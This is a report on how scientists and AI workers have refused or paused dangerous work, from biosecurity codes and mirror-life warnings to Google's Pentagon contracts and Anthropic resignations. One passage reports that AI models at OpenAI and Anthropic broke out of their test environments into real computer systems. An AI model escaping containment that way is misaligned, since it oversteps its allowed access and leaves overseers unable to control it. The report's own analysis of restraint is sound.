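Rappert and Malcolm Dando, a biologist at the University of Bradford, held seminars in life science departments to find out what scientists knew. They began in Britain in the mid-2000s and eventually met more than 2,000 people in over a dozen countries. They found little evidence that participants were familiar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which was then about thirty years old, knew about the debate over dual-use research, or thought that biology was adding to the threat of germ weapons. Because the seminars were group discussions, they do not give a reliable measure of how common this lack of awareness was.

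Universities rarely offered courses on the subject either. Giulio Mancini and James Revill surveyed 57 European universities in 2008 and found only three with a dedicated course unit on biosecurity, and all three units were optional.

The best-known figures on scientists' behaviour come from a survey that the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science published in 2009. They contacted 10,000 of the association's members in the life sciences, and nearly 2,000 responded. About 15 per cent of respondents had changed their work because they worried about misuse. Some had dropped or altered a project, left a collaboration or held back results.

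Only about a fifth of the sample responded, so the 15 per cent could be far from the true figure. If none of the non-respondents had changed anything, the share in the whole sample would be about 3 per cent. The true figure could also be higher than 15 per cent, but scientists who worry about misuse were probably more likely to respond. The researchers also had to rely on what people said they had done.

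Even the low estimate means that a couple of hundred scientists had changed their work, most of them apparently without a code or rule that required it. The survey is therefore better evidence that scientists act on conscience than that codes influence them. Some may also have changed their work to avoid the strict rules on dangerous germs that the United States introduced after the anthrax letters.

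Testing whether a code makes a difference requires comparing people who have one with similar people who don't. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill did this for software in 2018. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society. The code had no measurable effect on their decisions. A short exercise can't show what years of training might do, but it is a more direct test than any of the surveys of biologists.

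Nobody appears to have repeated the 2009 survey on the same scale. Dando and colleagues wrote in 2021 that considerable later evidence supported Australia's view that codes do not work without education. Dando has long campaigned for such education, so he is not neutral, but the lack of obvious success stories is consistent with his view.

### Would a code help someone refuse?

Supporters of codes argue that scientists can't refuse work they don't know is wrong. Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet institute director who defected in 1989, might have objected sooner if every biology student had learned about the Biological Weapons Convention. But a government that kept the treaty from its weapons scientists could have kept a code from them too. Codes also spread most easily in open societies, where a secret programme is already harder to run.

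A code could also make it easier to disobey an order. A junior researcher who tells a manager that the profession forbids an experiment may seem less disloyal than one who raises a personal objection. But the rule has to be specific. A duty to "promote a culture of responsible conduct", as in the Tianjin guidelines, gives no one grounds to refuse a particular experiment. A code would provide those grounds if it forbade the steps on Colonel David Huxsoll's list, such as making a germ more virulent.

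Whistleblowers need protection as well as encouragement. Three of the four codes include a duty to report, but none can stop an employer from firing anyone who reports or a government from arresting them, as happened to the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov. The OPCW notes that an employer can make a code enforceable by including it in employees' terms of employment. A university or company could include both a duty to report and a promise not to retaliate. These terms would cover research scientists who don't need a licence, but a secret weapons laboratory is unlikely to offer them.

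The main objection to codes is that governments can use them to look active while avoiding inspections. The American government's actions in 2001 support this suspicion, since it proposed a code within four months of rejecting the verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. But the rejection came first, so the code did not cause the talks to collapse. Chemists also have both a code and inspectors, so having a code does not rule out inspections.

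Governments find voluntary measures easier to accept. In February 2026, delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group agreed on a paragraph encouraging countries to teach scientists about the convention. They still could not agree on whether all verification measures had to be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Codes have taken up some of the diplomats' time, but talks on verification would probably have stalled anyway.

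### Doctors who refused to take part in executions

A code can have more force in a profession such as medicine, whose members need a licence. The American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to take part in executions. In February 2006, two anaesthetists withdrew hours before California was due to execute Michael Morales, because they might have had to step in if he woke or felt pain. A federal judge then required a licensed medical professional to give the injection, and the state could not find one willing to do it. California has not executed anyone since, though mostly because of lawsuits and a governor's moratorium.

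North Carolina's medical board went further in January 2007 and warned that it could discipline doctors who took part in executions. State law required a doctor to be present, so executions stopped. In 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board could not punish doctors for doing what the law required, but other lawsuits have kept executions from resuming.

In both states, refusal or the threat of punishment stopped something the government wanted to do. No code for biologists or chemists is known to have done the same. But executions are unusually easy to obstruct, because they have a public date and courts or laws required a medical professional to take part. Some other states have kept executions going by shielding doctors from discipline, hiding their names or using staff who are not doctors.

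Weapons programmes can hire in secret, and most research biologists do not need a licence. Even when a scientist has one, as Wouter Basson did, a professional body may take decades to act. A country could require a licence for anyone who works with dangerous germs, and the United States already requires a government security check before anyone handles the most dangerous ones. But a government could still approve its own weapons scientists.

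## When have scientists halted civilian research they thought too dangerous?

Most research that makes AI systems more capable is civilian, so pauses in ordinary science may be closer precedents for restraining it than boycotts of weapons work. Biologists have attempted at least four such pauses. They paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and with bird flu in 2012, and in 2015 the organisers of a summit asked them not to make gene-edited babies. Since 2024 many have agreed that nobody should build mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist.

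### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

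In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* notes that the technique also promised great advances in science and medicine, so few biologists wanted a long halt. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and ended the pause. They replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and kept a few experiments off limits.

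No one seems to have broken the pause itself. NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Within a year, San Francisco researchers racing to clone the insulin gene had used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and started again. By the end of the decade the experiments looked much safer than biologists had feared, and NIH relaxed the rules. James Watson said he regretted signing the letter.

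The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept germ weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the conference while it was building up Biopreparat, a germ-weapons programme that would use the techniques discussed there to make germs more dangerous.

### Bird flu

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

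The pause lasted a year, and nobody is known to have broken it. The researchers ended it themselves in January 2013, arguing that the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules to keep waiting. One of those countries was the United States, which announced its funding rules a few weeks later.

Despite its length, this pause delayed only follow-up work. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and journals published both papers in 2012. The American government later imposed a longer halt. In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu or two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful. It lifted the restriction in December 2017.

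### Gene-edited babies

By 2015 a cheap tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to change the genes of a human embryo, and a child born from that embryo could pass the changes on to later generations. That December, the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. Its organisers declared it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". They did not object to laboratory research on embryos.

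In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had warned the public. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

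The 2015 statement was clear about which step it forbade but not about when the ban would end, because nobody could say when society had reached a consensus. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, which critics saw as a retreat.

He Jiankui's punishment may have deterred others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead. The pause has no agreed end, and by 2025 some American start-ups were openly raising money to develop embryo editing.

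### What would a mirror organism be?

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. In a mirror organism, every such molecule would be reversed. A mirror organism could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to flip at once, so someone would have to build it.

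Researchers can already make some large mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA. Others are trying to build an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. If they succeed, someone could in principle use the same method to build a mirror cell from mirror-image parts. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, estimates that this is 10 to 30 years away on current trends.

Some biologists used to find the idea of mirror life very attractive. *Regenesis*, by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, suggested that mirror life would not interact with other life, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. Industry could then use mirror microbes that no virus could infect. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate (Ornes,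 *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). That year the foundation gave one team $4 million to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

A few scientists had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but nobody had studied the danger thoroughly. Ornes recounts that in 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to research biosecurity, including mirror life.

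### Why did its would-be makers change their minds?

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against making mirror life. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that some of the 38, including Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had hoped to make it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues write in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that most of the 38 had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk.

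They worried because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. To produce antibodies, for example, the body normally has to cut a germ's proteins into pieces, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed the host, in many species of animal and plant.

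Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use some common foods, such as ordinary sugar, but other nutrients have no handedness. Some ordinary bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on those nutrients alone, so their mirror versions could too.

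Adamala and colleagues did not think safety features would solve the problem. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium that needed an artificial nutrient to survive, but someone else could then remove that dependence fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people but not whole ecosystems. The benefits of mirror bacteria also seemed small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without a living cell.

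They therefore recommended that nobody make a mirror organism unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They also wanted to stop anyone from making two of its main components, a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules.

### Responses since 2024

Funders and researchers have mostly accepted the advice. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and that the earlier projects have shrunk or stopped. Ireland knows of no group now trying to make it.

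Scientific and international bodies have been more cautious about formal bans. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the 38 scientists had set up (National Academies). A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. WHO agreed in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that mirror life offered few foreseeable benefits and could cause catastrophic harm, but called for further discussion, not a ban. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people might misuse.

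The U.S. government went further in July 2026, when a footnote to its new rules on dangerous pathogen research listed creating mirror organisms among the work it will not fund. The rules allow most purely computational design and do not prohibit privately funded work, though universities that receive federal money have to report it. Huxiu noted in September that no government had yet outlawed making mirror life.

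A company could therefore still try to make a mirror organism. John Glass, one of the 38, told Noema for *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to keep its mirror organism safely contained. The Biological Weapons Convention would probably not forbid this, because making medicines is a peaceful purpose. Analysts at RAND, a research institute, have considered using the convention to ban mirror cells outright.

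### Who disagrees?

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Others point out that the immune system also recognises certain cell-surface sugars, which already occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms.

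An essay called *Mirror Life* compares the warnings about mirror bacteria with earlier fears about recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells, which it says brought benefits without the predicted disasters. That is a fair account of recombinant DNA, but biologists learned that those experiments were safe by doing them under strict precautions. If Adamala and colleagues are right, a single escape of mirror bacteria could be irreversible, so nobody could safely test them the same way.

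Researchers can test some of the claims without making a mirror organism. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to estimate how well mirror bacteria would grow on ordinary nutrients. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, thinks laboratories could also check fairly easily whether the immune system would fail to detect mirror bacteria. His computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them.

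The most practical disagreement is over whether to build a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins. A mirror one would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. According to WHO, some scientists think nobody should make a mirror ribosome. Fady would rather nobody did, but could accept it if researchers never put one into a cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory has made mirror enzymes and worked towards a mirror ribosome, did not sign the 2024 warning. He prefers rules against dangerous organisms, whether mirror or ordinary.

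### Conditions that made a pause easier

| Pause | Who could do the work | Forbidden step | Cost of stopping | Official backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A fast-growing number of laboratories | Two listed kinds of experiment | Seven months' delay | NIH rules from 1976 |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | A few specialised laboratories | Making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | A year's delay | American funding rules from 2013 |
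| Gene-edited babies, since 2015 | Fertility clinics with a gene-editing expert | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | A possible future market | Bans in many countries |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Making a mirror organism | A few research grants | American funding ban from 2026 |

Flu researchers could get nearly everyone who mattered to sign one letter. Gene editing was cheap and widespread, and one ambitious scientist with a small team was enough to break the rule. Mirror life research is still closer to bird flu research, because only a few groups have the skills and a project would take years. If those groups refuse, there may be nobody to replace them for a while. The UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and allow more people to attempt it, which could weaken this advantage.

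A sharp definition helped colleagues recognise that He Jiankui had crossed the line, but it did not stop him, and the people who knew beforehand kept quiet. For mirror life, the final step is just as clear, but the disputes are over the earlier steps. The hardest work would be over by the time someone was ready to assemble a mirror cell, so an agreement that covered only that step would leave very little time to object.

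Official support made the biggest difference to how long a pause lasted. The scientists who wanted to do the flu experiments decided when to end their own pause, and the government's later funding halt lasted three times as long. But a funder can restrain only people who need its money, and a prison sentence may come after the harm, as it did in He Jiankui's case.

None of the four pauses required anyone to give up a large existing income. The recombinant DNA pause ended before there was much of a biotechnology industry, and mirror-life researchers could move to related work on molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. AI companies, by contrast, earn their money from the capabilities a pause would hold back.

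## What have AI workers refused to do, and with what result?

AI workers have refused to work on military contracts more often than they have refused to make AI more capable. A military contract has a named customer and a purpose that many engineers already object to, while work on the next general-purpose model usually has neither.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The public learned in March 2018 that Google was helping. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. The number later reached about 4,000, and around a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ran out the following year.

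Google also published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. They still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the government certifications it needed.

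The Google protest won more from an employer than any other refusal by AI workers. Google gave up revenue and accepted a written limit, and nearly all the protesters kept their jobs. But Project Maven continued. Palantir, a data company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work. By 2024 American forces were using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million to expand it. Nobody has measured how much, if at all, the protest delayed the project.

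Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, was one of the two executives announcing the change. When an interviewer asked whether he had compromised, he answered that the world had become more dangerous and that the principles had not changed, because a project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh its harms. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, objects that this test is not a principle, since a company can reweigh benefits and harms whenever it likes. He has a point, because the 2018 version named things Google would not do, so employees could tell when it broke its word.

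In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven after the protest eight years earlier and might back out again. The same experience gave them a reason to demand contracts that did not let a supplier restrict how its technology was used.

### KAIST and Joseph Redmon

Fifty AI researchers announced in April 2018 that they would stop working with any part of KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university. It had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and they feared that the centre would develop autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Within days KAIST's president assured the researchers that it would not, and they called off the boycott.

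The boycott was well designed. The signers risked very little, while the university stood to lose visitors, joint projects and some of its reputation. The signers also asked for something specific, so KAIST knew how to end the dispute. But the centre stayed open, and the signers had no way to inspect it. KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott secured a useful public promise but didn't stop any work.

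In February 2020, Joseph Redmon, an American computer scientist, said he had stopped research on computer vision because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. He had created YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in an image quickly enough to work on live video, and had released the code for anyone to use. Other developers published a faster and more accurate version, YOLOv4, that April, and a company released YOLOv5 in June. Because Redmon had already published his method, others could improve it without him, so his refusal probably had even less effect than a physicist's departure from a secret project.

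### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that barred the military from using them for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

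In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products. In late February it told Anthropic to drop its two limits on how its products could be used by that Friday. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", which restricted the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the label illegal retaliation for speech. In June Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, rejected the company's petition to lift the label, and Fortune (2026) described the court fight as unresolved.

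On the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract kept the same two limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it. The Pentagon also reached agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies. A senior official said the Pentagon would never again rely on a single AI provider.

In this case a company's managers refused, and the company could lose far more in business than any employee could lose in salary, but the Pentagon still found replacements. Anthropic showed that a supplier could refuse and survive, which may matter to the next company that faces such a demand. But other companies also saw the government punish it.

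### Turner's plan to stop Google's deal

Google was negotiating with the Pentagon at the same time, and Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to stop it. He reasoned that Google would not care much if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but could not easily replace a few stars. He also thought a group of stars might break up, because Google could offer some of them huge bonuses to stay, which would discourage the rest. He built his plan around one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models.

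In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 5,000 people had signed it, including Hassabis, and DeepMind had signed as an organisation. Turner thought that anyone who took the pledge seriously would have to leave if Google let the Pentagon use its AI without firm limits.

About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose such a deal. In March Dean joined other researchers in signing a court brief that supported Anthropic, and the New York Times reported that the Google signatures added to some officials' doubts about the company. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate them, but Turner never got their verdict. In late April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,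 to refuse classified work altogether.

Google signed a classified contract that month that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over the government's lawful decisions. Managers told staff that offering the military the company's commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security.

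Turner left on 9 June and knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts and independent auditors because it can't count on principled employees to stand firm. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and guesses from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean made no such threat. This inference is weak, since Google might have signed even if Dean had threatened to leave. Dean did leave in August, months after the contract was signed (Fortune, 2026).

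An internal review succeeded where the petitions had failed. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. The reviewers knew what that technology was for, but under the April contract Google sells a general-purpose model that the military can run on classified systems, so reviewers and engineers may never learn of uses they would have refused to support.

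Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, had worked on moving power through the electricity grid more efficiently. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She also objected to Google's contract with the Israeli government. In her farewell letter, she told colleagues that the race to build general-purpose AI would do more harm than good.

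### A statement that chief executives could sign

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They worried that automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this research. The statement started with 1,134 signatures and soon had 1,171.

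The signers did not promise to refuse any work. They did not yet ask for a slowdown either (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). This helps explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory signed. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. Employees take little risk by signing a statement their boss has signed, and they put little pressure on the boss by doing so.

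The statement may still make later refusals easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who knows that a thousand colleagues share a worry has less reason to keep quiet about it than one who worries alone.

But many signers believed that nobody could stop alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop. The flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012 also had rivals, but they stopped together. Several signers of *Pacing the Frontier* direct research at the top American companies and could have proposed a short pause among themselves, although Chinese laboratories could have kept going.

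That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some testing. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). By then the statement had more than 1,300 signatures.

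### Jacob Coxon resigns and Evan Hubinger stays

Several people who left AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety. Gizmodo reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with an anxious but vague letter. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, describes him as one of several safety researchers who quit Anthropic and OpenAI around that time. When safety researchers leave, a company can build stronger models just as fast and may be less able to control them.

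Jacob Coxon worked on capability, spending three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In September 2026 he resigned and left the industry, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, he said, understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

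According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves to build such systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling AI far smarter than people. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

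Soviet germ-weapons scientists had a similar reason to keep working, but their American rivals had stopped, whereas Anthropic's rivals are building more powerful AI. AI researchers also know what they are working on and can quit without fear of the secret police, but most have stayed.

Hubinger has a better argument for staying at Anthropic than a pretraining researcher would. If he is right about the danger, people need to work on controlling AI, and the most capable models are inside AI companies. But his work may also make it easier for Anthropic to justify building the next model.

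Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or add protections.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention that grew when the heads of AI companies themselves called for a slowdown. There is no sign that the loss of Coxon's work delayed a model. Like the Soviet defectors, he had more influence by speaking out than by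 stopping work, though he revealed opinions inside the companies rather than a hidden programme.

### Staff pressure in the autumn

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October a small group of elite researchers had unusual influence over their employers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to settle its dispute with the Pentagon.

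OpenAI told Curi that it welcomed internal debate but based its policies on how fast its technology was advancing. Executives had other reasons to change course, since the public was turning against AI and some regulation looked inevitable. The employees may therefore be taking credit for decisions that managers would have made anyway.

All of these gains were political, and a company can make political concessions without slowing its research. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the trust it needed to keep its systems safe. Whether or not the allegations were true, the firings gave other employees who were thinking of exposing something reason to worry about their jobs.

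At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become. Staff pressure may have contributed to both decisions, but neither followed a refusal to work.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, as Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.

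*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also said Anthropic had weakened its responsible scaling policy in February by dropping its promises to pause unilaterally, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic had cited the policy two months earlier in its reply to Coxon.

The signers disagree about much else in AI. They include Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned to slow it down, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl also signed. About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and the organisers soon counted more than 1,000. None of those listed on the first day gave a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, so they had no labour to withhold from the companies they were criticising.

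The statement could still make Anthropic a less attractive place to work. Anthropic has recruited many people who want AI to go safely, and some of them might stay away if they stop believing that it is more careful than its rivals. That would slow Anthropic but not necessarily the industry, because the statement is aimed only at Anthropic, and competitors could hire the people who turn it down. It is too early to tell whether the statement has affected recruitment.

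### Do AI workers still have the power they had in 2018?

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, attributed the early successes to a shared culture and a shortage of talent. AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and felt responsible for how people used their work. Companies struggled to replace them, because demand for them was growing fast and a doctorate takes years. Hassabis said in 2019 that researchers had a lot of power and should "vote with their feet". In a small British survey that year, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might be harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

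Belfield also suggested that employees had a veto over military AI, because the government and managers could not go ahead without them. That was a reasonable reading of Maven, but it no longer held by April 2026, when Google signed its Pentagon contract despite the petitions. The 600 employees who objected were a tiny share of Google's workforce, and almost all of them stayed.

Belfield had wondered whether newcomers would share the older researchers' values. Amodei is reportedly worried that new hires at Anthropic have not come for its mission (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*; the headline is not a quotation). Many researchers still agree about the danger, as *Pacing the Frontier* and the replies to Coxon show, but they disagree about what someone who believes in it ought to do. The same disagreement exists outside the companies. *From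 hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike at Anthropic's headquarters, and a wider movement much less willing to take drastic steps.

Top AI researchers are still scarce. In 2018 an AI specialist with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. By 2025 companies were offering a few researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Those researchers have more bargaining power than anyone who signed the Maven letter. But they may give up a fortune in shares if they leave, a loss that the physicists who turned down missile-defence grants did not face.

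Less senior workers are probably becoming easier to do without. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and junior jobs made up a smaller share of technical hiring. The company still needed people to direct the agents and check their output, and human attention had become the main limit on how much the agents could do. If enough of those people refused, the work would slow. But senior researchers now hold more of the power to refuse, and some of the most senior run the programmes that others want to slow down.

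## Can dangerous AI work be defined sharply enough to refuse?

Most AI workers who refused military contracts could name a customer and a use. Someone who wants to refuse dangerous capability work first has to decide which of a company's many projects count.

A usable definition has to let researchers tell in advance whether a task is off limits, because refusing afterwards does not undo the work. Their colleagues have to be able to tell too, or they can neither support a refusal nor criticise someone who goes ahead. The definition also has to be hard to evade, since a company that wants the work done can rename a project or split it into parts that look harmless. The physicists' boycott of missile-defence money met all three requirements well because every grant had a named funder. The rule against assembling a mirror organism also meets them well.

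### Training compute and dangerous abilities

Lawmakers have often set thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute thresholds are attractive because companies have to plan large training runs and reserve chips for them, so the engineers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. Many of their colleagues know too, and it is hard to hide that many chips from the people who run them.

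Compute thresholds go out of date because a given amount of compute produces a better model every year. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

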